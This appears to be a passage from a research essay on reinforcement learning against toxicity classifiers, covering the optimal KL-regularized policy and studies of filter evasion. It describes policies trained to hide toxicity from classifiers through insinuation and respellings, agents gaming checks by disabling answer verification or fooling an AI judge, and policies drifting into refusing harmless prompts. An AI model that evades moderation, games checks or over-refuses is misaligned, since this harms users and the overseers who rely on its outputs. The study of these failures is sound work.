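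Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms*, added a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps a pool of candidates, favors the successful ones, and combines and alters them. The candidates were pieces of written advice, such as to avoid naming specific animals. Each agent had separate pools for evading the supervisor and for expressing itself clearly. The algorithm favored advice with a high value of

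S*ᵢ*/T*ᵢ* + *c* · √(ln T / T*ᵢ*)

where S*ᵢ* is how often strategy *i* had succeeded, T*ᵢ* is how often the agent had tried it, T is the total number of tries across the pool, and *c* is a constant. The first term rewards advice that has worked, and the second gives rarely tried advice a chance. A language model merged pairs of strategies and wrote new ones in response to recent violations.

The researchers ran 15 trials of 50 rounds, with up to five turns in a round. Out of a possible 250 turns per trial, the most successful model, GPT-4o, completed 84.2 when the agents had to exchange four-digit passwords and 136.2 in a pet sale, so the supervisor was still stopping many conversations early. Accuracy also stayed low in the password game, where agents alluded to digits through phases of the moon and autumn leaves. The pet sale was easier to discuss indirectly. Agents called a parrot a "tropical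 chatterbird" and Japanese yen "Rising Sun coins".

Forty human reviewers gave GPT-4o's conversations average scores of at least about 3.4 out of 5 on most measures, including how easily they grasped the unstated meaning. But they saw only successful conversations, and they rated clarity instead of trying to work out the passwords themselves.

The agents mostly used metaphor and indirect description, and rarely invented code words like "panini". Cai and colleagues think the models' earlier training inclined them toward conventional language. They also note that pairs of agents lack the wider community in which a new term can spread. Instructions in the prompts to keep communication natural also influenced the wording, so its resemblance to human language is weaker evidence of what pressure from a filter produces by itself.

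Neither simulation used reinforcement learning. The first relied on prompting and reflection, and the second added evolutionary search. In both, the models' weights stayed fixed while the advice in their prompts changed. As in reinforcement learning, successful behavior becomes more common. However, a language model had put every strategy into words, whereas reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of outputs directly and can strengthen a pattern that nobody has described.

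### Policies without readers

In the 2025 simulation, a conversation that passed the supervisor but conveyed nothing scored zero for accuracy. A reward based only on passing the filter has no equivalent score, so the policy gains only from lowering D in the evader's formula, U · (1 − D).

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) set up translation as a game between agents that had first learned to produce natural language. When the reward measured only success at the task, the agents' messages could drift far from natural language. Combining two constraints worked best, one favoring text to which a language model assigns high probability and the other tying the messages to images.

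The KL penalty discourages gibberish, but it doesn't protect any particular meaning. A reward for conveying a specific message comes closer to doing that, but if the reader is another model, it may not interpret the message as people would. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) describes agents that took "Mike has a hat" to mean that Mike has a yellow hat, in a context where that inference wasn't valid. A policy rewarded for keeping a message understandable to another model could similarly settle on wording that people misread.

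More capable models don't necessarily write more legibly. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models incomplete reasoning traces (the working a model writes out before its answer) and measured how much the traces helped them finish the task. Across 84,000 traces from 12 models, those from the highest-performing models were among the least useful. This evidence is indirect, because the readers were models and the traces weren't written to evade a filter.

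A policy rewarded only for getting past the filter may still produce algospeak, since its base model may have learned some from people's posts. But it isn't under the pressure to be understood by readers that shaped that wording.

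## What decides which evasion tactic a policy finds?

Reinforcement learning starts from a base model, so the evasion tactic a policy finds depends both on how much reward each tactic earns and on how often the base model already used it. When training includes a KL penalty, an exact formula combines these two factors for an ideal policy and gives testable predictions.

### The ideal trained policy

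Take a single prompt and write r(*y*) for the reward of an output *y* before the KL penalty, so that it covers the toxicity reward and any message reward. Training looks for the policy π with the highest value of

Σ π(*y*) r(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) log [π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)]

where π₀ is the base model. The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one output to another can't raise the total. As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows step by step, this means that r(*y*) − β log [π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)] must have the same value for every output. Solving for π gives

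π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) · exp(r(*y*)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an update of beliefs, with the base model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence.

The formula is easiest to use as a comparison between two outputs *a* and *b*:

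π\*(*a*)/π\*(*b*) = [π₀(*a*)/π₀(*b*)] · exp([r(*a*) − r(*b*)]/β)

Outputs with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the base model. A rarer output can become more likely than a more common one only if it gets a higher reward, and β determines how much higher. One extra point of reward multiplies the rarer output's odds relative to the other by 2.7 at β = 1 and by 148 at β = 0.2. The same is true of a whole tactic if all the outputs that use it get the same reward.

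### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A base model answers a hostile prompt with benign text 60% of the time, open abuse 30%, euphemistic abuse 9.9% and misspelled abuse 0.1%. The filter catches only open abuse, and β is 0.2.

A filter-only reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing. Benign, euphemistic and misspelled outputs pass, so the formula multiplies each of their shares by e⁵, or about 148.4, and leaves the share of open abuse unchanged. The results are 89.05 for benign text, 14.69 for euphemism, 0.15 for misspelling and 0.30 for open abuse. Dividing each by their total, 104.19, gives the second column of figures below. The last two columns use the same arithmetic with other rewards.

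| Output | Base model | Filter-only reward | Message reward added | Filter also catches euphemism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 60% | 85.5% | 3.8% | 52.3% |
| Openly toxic | 30% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 26.1% |
| Euphemistic toxic | 9.9% | 14.1% | 93.3% | 8.6% |
| Misspelled toxic | 0.1% | 0.14% | 0.9% | 12.9% |

With the filter-only reward, toxic output falls from 40% to 14.5%, but the evasion rate rises from 25% to 98% because the policy drops almost all of the open abuse, not because it learns a new disguise. Everything that already passed the filter grows by the same factor of 1.42, so undetected toxic text rises from 10% of all outputs to 14.2%.

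Stronger training would barely change this. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as β approaches zero, the ideal policy for a pass/fail reward approaches the "filtered model", which is the base model with its failing outputs removed. In the example, 70% of the base model's outputs pass, so misspelled abuse could never exceed 0.1/70, or 0.143%, of the trained policy's outputs. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) likewise proves that a pass/fail reward multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same factor.

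If the developer adds a message reward of 1 for keeping the toxic meaning, euphemism and misspelling earn 2, while benign text and open abuse earn 1. Euphemism then rises to 93.3% of outputs. Misspelling earns just as much, but it stays 99 times rarer than euphemism because it started 99 times rarer. To become as common, it would have to earn about 0.92 more than euphemism, which is β times the natural logarithm of 99.

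If the filter also catches euphemism and training starts again from the base model, misspelling is the only tactic that earns a reward of 2, and its share rises to 12.9%. The other three kinds of output earn 1 each and keep their old proportions relative to one another. Open abuse returns to 26.1% because it gains as much from the message reward as it loses by failing the filter. A developer could prevent this return by giving the filter more weight. With β at 0.1 instead of 0.2, misspelling would reach 95.7%, so a patch that seems to work under a strong KL penalty may fail under a weaker one.

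The same β can put very different pressure on the policies in two experiments, however, because its effect depends on how often the base model already passes. Dymetman calculates that for 90% of outputs to pass, β must be about 0.23 if the base model passes 10% of the time and 0.45 if it passes half the time.

### Tactics that training never samples

The formula compares all possible outputs, but a policy learns only from the ones it samples. If a tactic has probability *s* in each sample, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* independent samples is

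1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

A tactic with a probability of one in a million per sample has about a 9.5% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples. In about 90% of such runs, it never appears, so training can't reinforce it. Misspelled abuse, with a probability of 0.1%, would appear about 100 times in a run of that size.

For rare tactics, the formula can be badly wrong about what a real run will do. If we lower β to 0.05 in the last setup of the example and replace misspelling with a disguise that the base model uses once in a million outputs, the ideal policy would use that disguise 99.8% of the time. But a run of 100,000 samples would probably never produce it.

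*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an output's starting probability matters by rewarding models for producing one line from a film. Qwen2-7B wrote the line in 3.52% of samples before training and 99.9% after. Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.48% to 10.0%, and Qwen2-1.5B from 0.31% to 0.71%. Qwen3-8B didn't produce the line in 10,000 samples before training, and it never learned to.

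These models differ in more than their starting probabilities, so Clay and colleagues also varied the probability within each model. After they fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on the line, the probability started at 14% and reached 98.7%. After they trained the line out of the model, the probability stayed at zero. The results don't point to a universal threshold, though. On a mathematics problem, another model started at 3.9% and reached only 10.2%.

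The rewards in those runs were all or nothing. Clay and colleagues then tried graded rewards, which also give credit for getting closer. Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50% when rewarded for similarity to the film line, and the success rate on the mathematics problem rose to 92.2% with partial credit for intermediate steps.

A toxicity classifier's raw score is also graded. If each altered letter lowers the score a little, training could reach a heavily disguised spelling in small steps, even though the base model would almost never write it outright. A guard model that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" doesn't reward those steps. The graded rewards in the experiment led toward one known target, but a toxicity score also falls when the policy becomes politer. The policy may well become politer instead, since that is easier, unless a message reward prevents it.

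### Warm starts, prompts and temperature

A developer can make a tactic more likely with a warm start, which means fine-tuning the model on examples of the tactic before reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with an arithmetic puzzle that models could either solve or cheat on by tampering with the code. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which cheated. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated more than 96% of the time in the final evaluation, but Llama-3.1-8B still hardly cheated.

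The examples may also have determined how the models cheated. Some of o4-mini's solutions disabled the check on the answer, and Qwen2.5-7B nearly always cheated the same way. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat without a warm start, changed the puzzle's target number instead. The two Qwen models also differ in size, so the comparison is only suggestive.

In *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023) used a warm start to train a policy that evades toxicity classifiers. They fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on toxic replies that GPT-3.5 had written with euphemism, sarcasm, metaphor and similar devices, then used the fine-tuned model as both the starting policy and the reference for the KL penalty. Insinuation was therefore common in the samples from the first step of reinforcement learning, and the KL penalty did not discourage it. Insinuation by such a policy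 is weak evidence that an ordinary base model would discover the tactic under the same reward.

Prompts have a similar effect, because the base model's probabilities depend on the prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hinted at the available cheats in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before its task. A request to write sarcastically would similarly bring sarcasm into the samples, where training could reinforce it.

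Sampling temperature makes unlikely text more or less likely without favoring any particular tactic. At temperature T, the sampler raises the probability of each token (a word or fragment of a word) to the power 1/T and rescales the results. With two possible tokens at 99.9% and 0.1%, a temperature of 1.5 raises the rarer one to about 1%. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) warns that methods of this kind often produce incoherent text and don't guarantee that useful rare outputs get sampled.

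*A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2024) compared two training temperatures for a paraphrasing model that learned to fool sentiment classifiers. Neither temperature was clearly better. On film reviews, raising it from 0.85 to 1.15 increased the success rate from 41.8% to 46.8% with one method of generating test outputs but lowered it from 66.0% to 37.3% with another.

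### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes the optimal policy, which real training may not reach. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that common algorithms optimize only an approximation of the objective. Dymetman adds that a language model may be unable to represent the ideal distribution. At a small β, the policy may then concentrate on a few passing outputs instead of keeping the base model's proportions.

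The formula also doesn't apply to recipes that drop the KL penalty. With a pass/fail reward and no penalty, benign text, euphemism and other disguises all get the same maximum reward if they pass, and so does any mixture of them. The result then depends on the starting point and the path training happens to take.

The order of discovery matters because each update compares an output's reward with the average. Suppose a policy already uses euphemism in most of its outputs and earns close to 2 on average. A misspelling that also earns 2 is then barely above average, so training hardly reinforces it. A tactic found early can therefore keep the policy from learning an equally good one found later. Chance has a large influence on which tactic a policy learns, and Roth and colleagues saw substantial differences between runs that were identical except for their random seed, the number that fixes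 a run's random choices.

Experiments on mathematics and coding tasks suggest that training can easily eliminate rare outputs. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes problems that a base model can solve given enough attempts, but may no longer be able to solve after training on a limited number of samples. Wu and colleagues compared models before and after training, using many attempts per question. After training, ProRL-1.5B-v2 solved 48 questions that its base model had never solved, but no longer solved 175 that the base model could. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that this narrowing happens mainly early in training and that models can explore further with prolonged training. A short run may therefore show a narrower range of tactics than a longer one would find.

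Tokenization makes some spellings harder for a model to produce than a person would expect. A common word is often a single token, while a respelling is a string of unusual fragments. *TokSuite* (2025) gives the example of typing "doctor" as "doctro", which can break the word into unfamiliar pieces. *LiteToken* (2026) shows that one extra letter in "assembly" can leave the fragment "sembly", a token that some models have rarely seen. The probability of a spelling is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so if a respelling needs three fragments and each has a 5% chance, the model writes it about once in 8,000 attempts.

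Models also differ in how well they know the letters inside their tokens. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) asked models to spell out single tokens, and LLaMA3-8B got 94% right while Amber-6.7B got 59%, though each model had its own set of tokens. A model may need less of this knowledge to produce a respelling that people often post, because the base model may have learned its sequence of fragments whole. It could then write "seggs" easily but struggle to invent a similar respelling of another word.

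### Predictions

If the formula and the sampling limit are roughly right, experiments should show the following.

1. With a filter-only reward, total toxicity falls while the evasion rate among the remaining toxic texts rises.
2. A pass/fail filter-only reward doesn't turn a rare disguise into a common one, as long as a KL penalty holds the policy near its base model.
3. With a message reward, the policy settles on the passing tactic that its base model used most. If base models insinuate more often than they misspell, this will be implicit toxicity.
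4. When a developer patches the filter against that tactic and trains again, the next most common passing tactic grows, and it grows more when β is small.
5. Without a warm start, a helpful prompt or a graded reward, policies rarely find tactics that the base model almost never samples, such as a newly invented code word.
6. Policies share more tactics with people when those tactics are old and widespread enough to be common in the base model's training text. They can also adopt odd outputs that no person would post, provided that the base model sometimes produces them and they earn the reward.
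7. When several rare tactics pass the filter, runs with different random seeds settle on different ones.

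## Does a policy learn to hide toxicity or to stop producing it?

A policy can lower its toxicity score by writing fewer toxic replies or by writing toxic replies that the classifier misses. To tell which has happened, a held-out judge has to estimate how many outputs are truly toxic and how many of those the classifier passes. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of all outputs that are toxic and undetected:

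undetected toxic share = toxic share × evasion rate

A rising evasion rate isn't enough to show that a policy has learned to hide toxicity. In the worked example above, the rate reached 98% although the policy had learned no new disguise. A growing undetected share is better evidence, but that share also rose somewhat in the example.

### Refusing is the easiest way to pass

In the Qwen3-4B experiment described earlier, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compared two rewards. The guard-only reward was 1 if Qwen3Guard passed both the reasoning and the answer, and 0 otherwise. A "controversial" rating counted as a failure. The hybrid reward started from a helpfulness score H, which a second model gave each answer.

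| Reply | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|
| Unsafe reasoning or answer | min(−10, H) |
| Refusal | min(−5, H) |
| Anything else | H |

The reward was at most −10 for an unsafe reply and at most −5 for a refusal, so the policy did best with answers that the guard model passed and the helpfulness model scored highly.

The training prompts came from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests, some plain and some disguised to get past a model's safeguards. The team sampled eight replies to each prompt and dropped the prompt if all eight were safe or all eight were unsafe, since identical rewards provide no training signal. The test used 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. The team scored the replies with two models that were not used to compute the reward, Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model, and WildGuard, a guard model from outside the Qwen team.

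| Training | Safe according to Qwen3-235B | Safe according to WildGuard | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without visible reasoning: before | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Guard-only reward | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Hybrid reward | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |
| With visible reasoning: before | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% |
| Guard-only reward | 99.7% | 100.0% | 95.2% |
| Hybrid reward | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% |

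Under the guard-only reward, the policy stopped producing harmful text by refusing nearly everything in the test. If the 96.6% refusal rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the policy refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless ones. It still answered requests on other benchmarks. Its win rate on ordinary requests fell only from 9.5% to 8.5%, and its mathematics score hardly changed.

Under the formula for the ideal policy, a pass/fail reward should make no passing reply less likely, so the formula doesn't predict this collapse into refusal. Before training, WildGuard rated 64.7% of the replies safe and 12.9% were refusals, so at least 51.8% were safe replies that weren't refusals. After training, such replies made up at most 3.4%. Qwen3Guard may have passed fewer of the original replies than WildGuard did, but even by Qwen3-235B's stricter count, at least 34.6% of them were safe and not refusals.

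A likely reason is that the formula treats each prompt separately, while a network uses the same weights for all of them. A refusal passes the filter on any prompt, so every rewarded refusal also makes refusals more likely on other prompts. A weak KL penalty would speed this up. Any disguise that worked on every prompt could in principle spread the same way, if the policy sampled it often enough for training to reinforce it.

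### What two judges can show

Under the hybrid reward, the policy refused only about one in twenty prompts, although most of the prompts asked for something harmful. Its other replies could be harmless redirections or harmful answers that a guard model misses.

The judges disagree about how many of the replies were safe. Without visible reasoning, Qwen3-235B rated 86.5% of them safe and WildGuard rated 98.1% safe, a gap of 11.6 percentage points. The gap was 17.2 points before training, so it is not evidence that training taught the policy to hide harm. Qwen3-235B may be stricter about borderline replies.

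The figures look different as a share of the replies that Qwen3-235B rated unsafe. Before training, it rated 52.5% of replies unsafe, and WildGuard must have passed at least about a third of those (17.2 out of 52.5). After hybrid training, it rated only 13.5% unsafe, and WildGuard must have passed at least about 86% of those (11.6 out of 13.5). If Qwen3-235B's ratings were correct, harmful replies became much rarer while the share that evaded WildGuard rose steeply, which is the pattern predicted for a filter-only reward. But the same numbers would appear if many of the replies were false alarms by Qwen3-235B, since a reward based on another guard model wouldn't train the policy to avoid them. People would have to read the disputed replies to determine which explanation is correct.

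Qwen3-235B is also not fully independent of the reward. The Qwen team used several of its own models, including a version of Qwen3-235B, to label Qwen3Guard's training data. The guard model may therefore miss some of the same harms as those labelers, and any harm that both judges missed would count as safe in both columns.

Other developers avoid mass refusal by using different rewards for different prompts. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) applies a moderation score only to harmful prompts. On harmless and ambiguous prompts, the policy is rewarded for completing the task, so it loses that reward if it refuses everything. But the moderation score is still the main reward on harmful prompts, and a harmful reply mistakenly scored as safe still receives the full reward.

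### Over-refusal without a toxicity classifier

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, saw a similar drift toward refusal in models that answer questions about images. Their simplest reward searched each reply for stock refusal phrases, without using a toxicity classifier, and compared the result with a label for the prompt's risk. A model gained 3 points for refusing a risky prompt and lost 3 for answering it. It gained 1.5 for answering a harmless prompt and lost 1.5 for refusing it.

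The policy doesn't receive the risk label. If prompts of a certain kind are risky with probability *p*, refusing them earns on average

6*p* − 3(1 − *p*)

more than answering. This is positive as soon as *p* exceeds one third, so the policy gains by refusing whole classes of prompts that are mostly harmless. Yao and colleagues built in the tilt deliberately. They also gave ambiguous prompts 2 points for a refusal and 0.5 for an answer.

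A larger model then judged the replies. It counted a reply as reward hacking if it refused needlessly, used a stock template or ignored the question. The smallest policy, with 2 billion parameters, hacked the reward in 42.6% of its replies to clear-cut prompts, and in 48.1% when the data included ambiguous ones. A policy with 32 billion parameters hacked the reward in 18.3% of cases, but the judge still scored 54.9% of its replies below those the model gave before reinforcement learning.

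Rewarding words that also appear in a reference answer lowered the rate on clear-cut prompts at every policy size, to 25.5% for the smallest and 11.9% for the largest. This works like a message reward, because a stock refusal contains little of what the reference says. Yao and colleagues then added a reward for naming objects in the image and a penalty for unsupported words, and the rates rose slightly, to 27.7% and 14.1%. A policy can earn the object reward by listing objects without using them to answer.

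The study shows that a lopsided reward readily produces refusals. It provides little evidence about disguised toxicity, because the reward checked for refusal phrases and the judge mainly looked for unhelpful replies.

### What earlier detoxification removed

Developers were using toxicity rewards before chatbots commonly refused requests. In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) trained the smallest version of GPT-2 to continue sentences, using a reward from their own classifier. To evaluate the model, they sampled 20 continuations of each prompt and scored their toxicity with Perspective. For toxic prompts, at least one continuation scored 0.5 or higher 70% of the time before training and 4% after.

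Wu and colleagues used Perspective both to reward the policy and to measure its toxicity, so even their lowest toxicity figure, 0.081 with a reward after every sentence, could partly reflect Perspective's errors. Faal and colleagues reduced this problem by using a second classifier. But they trained it on 1.8 million comments published by Jigsaw, which also built Perspective, so the two classifiers may well miss the same toxic text.

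Faal and colleagues also tried training without the KL penalty. The five continuations they printed were mostly repeated word fragments or stock phrases about government reports, and none contained a disguised insult. A policy may never need to disguise toxicity if nothing keeps its output close to ordinary language.

The gains were smaller in *Let the Models Respond* (Scalena, Sarti and colleagues, 2023), which trained two chat models using a hate-speech classifier as the reward and also measured toxicity with Perspective. On toxic prompts, the share of toxic replies fell from 0.13 to 0.10 for one model and from 0.10 to 0.08 for the other. Fine-tuning on written replies to hate speech did about as well or slightly better. In the published examples, the models trained with the reward answered abuse with bland or friendly remarks, some barely relevant.

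Newer methods can still have the same circularity. *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cleans the training text instead of rewarding the model. A language model rewrites each toxic passage several times, a classifier scores the toxicity of each version, and the program keeps the one with the best weighted sum of low toxicity and closeness in meaning to the original. The same classifier later measures the toxicity of models trained on the result. This rule could favor a hateful claim in polite wording, because such a rewrite keeps the meaning and lowers the score. Measuring how often that happens would require a different judge.

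### When the remaining alarms are false

Human raters found the opposite of evasion in one set of detoxified models. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) tested three methods on a model with 1.4 billion parameters: removing toxic documents from its training data, filtering its outputs with a classifier, and using a small classifier to steer its internal activations as it wrote. At least three people rated each sampled continuation.

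Average toxicity fell by both the raters' and Perspective's scores, so the methods did remove toxic text. But after the strongest measures, most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 were false positives, according to the raters. Mentions of identity were a common cause. In the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

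This can happen simply because detoxification removes a larger share of the toxic texts than of the harmless ones. Suppose a classifier flags 90 toxic texts and 10 harmless ones. If detoxification removes 95% of the toxic texts and half of the harmless ones, an average of 4.5 toxic and 5 harmless texts remain, so more than half of the remaining flags are false. Pushing the score down further would mainly remove harmless text. Welbl and colleagues found that filtering the training data already made the model worse at modeling text about minority ethnic groups and text in African-American English.

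None of the three methods was reinforcement learning, which limits the comparison. The output filter drew up to four continuations and returned the first with a very low toxicity score, or the lowest-scoring one if none qualified. Choosing among four samples can make any particular output at most four times as likely, so a disguise that the model used once in a thousand outputs would still appear less than once in 250. Reinforcement learning repeats the selection thousands of times and uses the results to update the weights, so it could make the same disguise common.

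### Paying a policy for hidden toxicity

Wen and colleagues tried to generate toxic text that classifiers miss. They first asked GPT-3.5 for implicitly toxic replies, without any training. Human annotators found 56.9% of the replies toxic, and the five classifiers in the study missed between 58% and 97% of those. The researchers then trained LLaMA-13B in three stages to produce toxic replies that classifiers would miss more often.

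1. Warm start. This was the fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's insinuating replies described earlier. The queries came from conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke chatbots.
2. Reward model. The warm-started policy wrote several replies to each query, and GPT-3.5 labeled each one as non-toxic, openly toxic or implicitly toxic. A second LLaMA-13B learned to score implicitly toxic replies above both other kinds.
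3. Reinforcement learning. The policy earned the reward model's score, minus a penalty for being caught by a toxicity classifier and a KL penalty.

For each pair of replies in stage 2, training minimized

−log σ(R(*x*, *y*⁺) − R(*x*, *y*⁻))

where *y*⁺ is the implicitly toxic reply, *y*⁻ is the other one, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the gap between the two scores grows. In stage 3 the full reward was

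R(*x*, *y*) − 5 · P(toxic) − 0.1 · KL

R serves as the message reward here, although it rewards an indirect form as well as a toxic meaning. The labels behind it were noisy. When the researchers checked GPT-3.5's labels, nearly 30% of the replies it had marked non-toxic were implicitly toxic.

Only one of the five classifiers, a small model trained on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD) data, was used in the training. The other four were Perspective, OpenAI's Moderation service, a classifier trained on the ToxiGen collection of machine-written hate speech, and Davinci003, an OpenAI language model that the researchers prompted to act as a judge. Three English majors labeled every reply as toxic or non-toxic, and the evasion rates are based on their labels. For comparison, the first column of figures gives the rates on toxic text from BAD itself.

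| Classifier | BAD collection | After warm start | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAD (used in the reward) | 24.85% | 64.29% | 90.16% |
| ToxiGen | 55.28% | 69.05% | 82.51% |
| Davinci003 | 26.25% | 58.34% | 62.85% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 82.11% | 94.64% | 97.81% |
| Perspective | 76.77% | 97.03% | 99.55% |

Detection fell most for the classifier used in the reward, as one would expect if the policy was exploiting that classifier's particular errors. The policy also evaded the other four more often, which suggests that some of what it learned was more general. But the test had only 311 queries. With one reply per query, humans would have labeled about 168 replies toxic before reinforcement learning and 183 after it. The number of toxic replies that BAD missed rose from about 108 to 165, far too large an increase to be chance, but the small increase for Davinci003 could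 easily be noise.

The researchers also sampled five replies per query from the warm-started model and fine-tuned it further on the replies that the reward model ranked highest. The evasion rate on BAD reached only 68.64%. Reinforcement learning, which kept sampling from the improving policy and penalized detection directly, achieved a much higher rate.

### The message reward decides

Wen and colleagues repeated the training without one part of the reward. They reported the evasion rate averaged over the five classifiers. The last column is that rate multiplied by the toxic share.

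| Reward | Toxic outputs | Average evasion rate | Undetected toxic outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start only | 54.02% | 76.67% | 41% |
| Full reward | 58.84% | 86.58% | 51% |
| No classifier penalty | 54.61% | 81.75% | 45% |
| No message reward | 20.90% | 86.34% | 18% |

The full reward taught the policy to hide toxicity. Toxic outputs were about as common as before, and the difference of 15 replies could be chance. But the share of them that got past the classifiers rose from roughly 41% to 51%.

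Without the message reward, the policy mostly stopped producing toxicity. Its evasion rate was almost the same as the fully trained policy's, but the toxic share and the undetected share both fell by more than half. As predicted for a filter-only reward, toxicity fell while the evasion rate among the remaining toxic replies rose. The 86.34% evasion rate comes from only about 65 toxic replies, so the exact size of that rise is uncertain.

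The fall from 41% to 18% is also informative. A pass/fail reward would have given an undetected insult as much as a polite reply, and undetected toxicity should not have fallen. But this penalty used the classifier's raw score. With a weight of 5 and a KL weight of 0.1, the ideal formula multiplies the relative odds of a reply by

exp(5 × 0.05 / 0.1) ≈ 12

if its toxicity score is just 0.05 lower. A polite reply that scores slightly below an insinuation can therefore gain on it quickly, even if the classifier would never have flagged either.

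When the researchers moderately increased the weight of the classifier penalty, evasion improved and toxicity stayed about the same. When they increased it too far, toxicity dropped substantially. So the same model, with the same warm start, could learn either to hide toxic content or to stop producing it, depending on how heavily the reward weighted toxicity relative to the classifier penalty.

### Did the policy rediscover insinuation?

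These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen a human evasion tactic, but the warm start makes them weak evidence that it can find one unaided. The prompt for the warm-start data gave GPT-3.5 the option of using "euphemism, circumlocution, sarcasm, metaphor, and other figurative language", and the reward model's labeling instructions described implicit toxicity in nearly the same terms.

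One run had no penalty for replies that a toxicity classifier caught, yet the average evasion rate still rose from 76.67% to 81.75%. Adding the penalty raised it to 86.58%. So about half of the total increase came from the reward model's preference for indirect replies, and the other half is the better measure of the penalty's effect.

A count of the devices in the finished policy's toxic replies supports the same conclusion. Wen and colleagues sampled 50 queries and labeled by hand how the replies conveyed their meaning. In the policy based on LLaMA-13B, the four devices named in the warm-start prompt made up 84% of those found, and sarcasm was the most common at 34.9%. In a smaller policy with 1.3 billion parameters, every device found was one of those four. The larger policy also used antithesis and rhetorical questions, which the prompt hadn't named, but GPT-3.5's replies contain both,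 so the warm start may have supplied these too. Wen and colleagues labeled the policies' replies only after reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from the count whether training changed the mix.

A stricter test would start with an ordinary base model and no examples of evasion. The message reward would be the same for open and disguised toxicity, so only the classifier penalty would favor disguise. Human raters would label outputs from before and after training. If insinuation became more common after training, the cause would be the classifier's blind spots combined with habits the base model had learned from people's writing. The filter-only experiments above also used ordinary models, but refusals, pleasantries and nonsense scored as well as disguised toxicity would have, so those experiments don't test what happens when the policy has to keep the toxic meaning.

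A small example from tool use comes closer to untaught evasion. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes models that can call outside tools, such as a program that runs code. To make a model refuse malicious requests, the developers penalized any reply containing the tag that marks a tool call. The model could still try to invoke tools without the tag, so they added a classifier that checked whether the reply actually refused. The tag rule worked like a word list with one entry, and the forbidden behavior continued without the listed string. This may have been an existing habit that the rule didn't cover, rather than something the penalty taught the model.

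## Which tricks do policies find, and do people use them too?

Wen and colleagues taught their policy to insinuate before reinforcement learning began, so they partly chose its tactics. Roth and colleagues started from a model that had only learned to paraphrase, rewarded it for fooling text classifiers, and listed what it tried. The classifiers labelled the sentiment of film reviews and financial news, and the type of a question. None of them labelled toxicity, so the experiment is good evidence about the kinds of rewording a policy tries, but only indirect evidence about how it would disguise an insult.

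### A paraphraser trained to fool classifiers

The policy was a version of T5, an older language model from Google. It received a sentence that the classifier had labeled correctly and wrote a new version. If V is the resulting fall in the classifier's confidence in the correct label, the reward before the KL penalty was

r = max(0, min(10, 35 · δ · V))

where δ is 1 if the new version passed every validity check and 0 if it failed any. A fall in confidence from 0.95 to 0.75 earned 35 × 0.2 = 7. Any fall of more than about 0.29 earned the maximum of 10.

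The validity checks did the work of a message reward:

- A model trained to detect contradictions had to give less than a 20% chance that the new sentence contradicted the original.
- A model that compares meanings had to give the two sentences a similarity of at least 0.8.
- A third model had to rate the new sentence as probably acceptable English.
- The two sentences had to be within 30 characters of each other in length.
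- The new sentence could not begin or end with a contrast phrase such as "however" unless the original did.

A sentence that failed a check earned nothing, however thoroughly it fooled the classifier, because δ multiplies the rest of the reward. Wen and colleagues summed their reward terms, so their policy could give up some of the message reward for a better classifier score.

Roth and colleagues added the last two checks by trial and error, after the policy had found shortcuts. It wrote very short sentences and added words such as "although" and "nonetheless", which soften a review whatever its opinion. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a set of test tasks for AI agents, reports a similar fix. An agent in training learned to put increasingly complex code in its output, which led the language model judging it to accept wrong answers. The developers stopped this by adding a check on style.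 In both cases, the tactics that remained depended partly on which ones the developers had noticed and banned.

### How many successes kept their meaning

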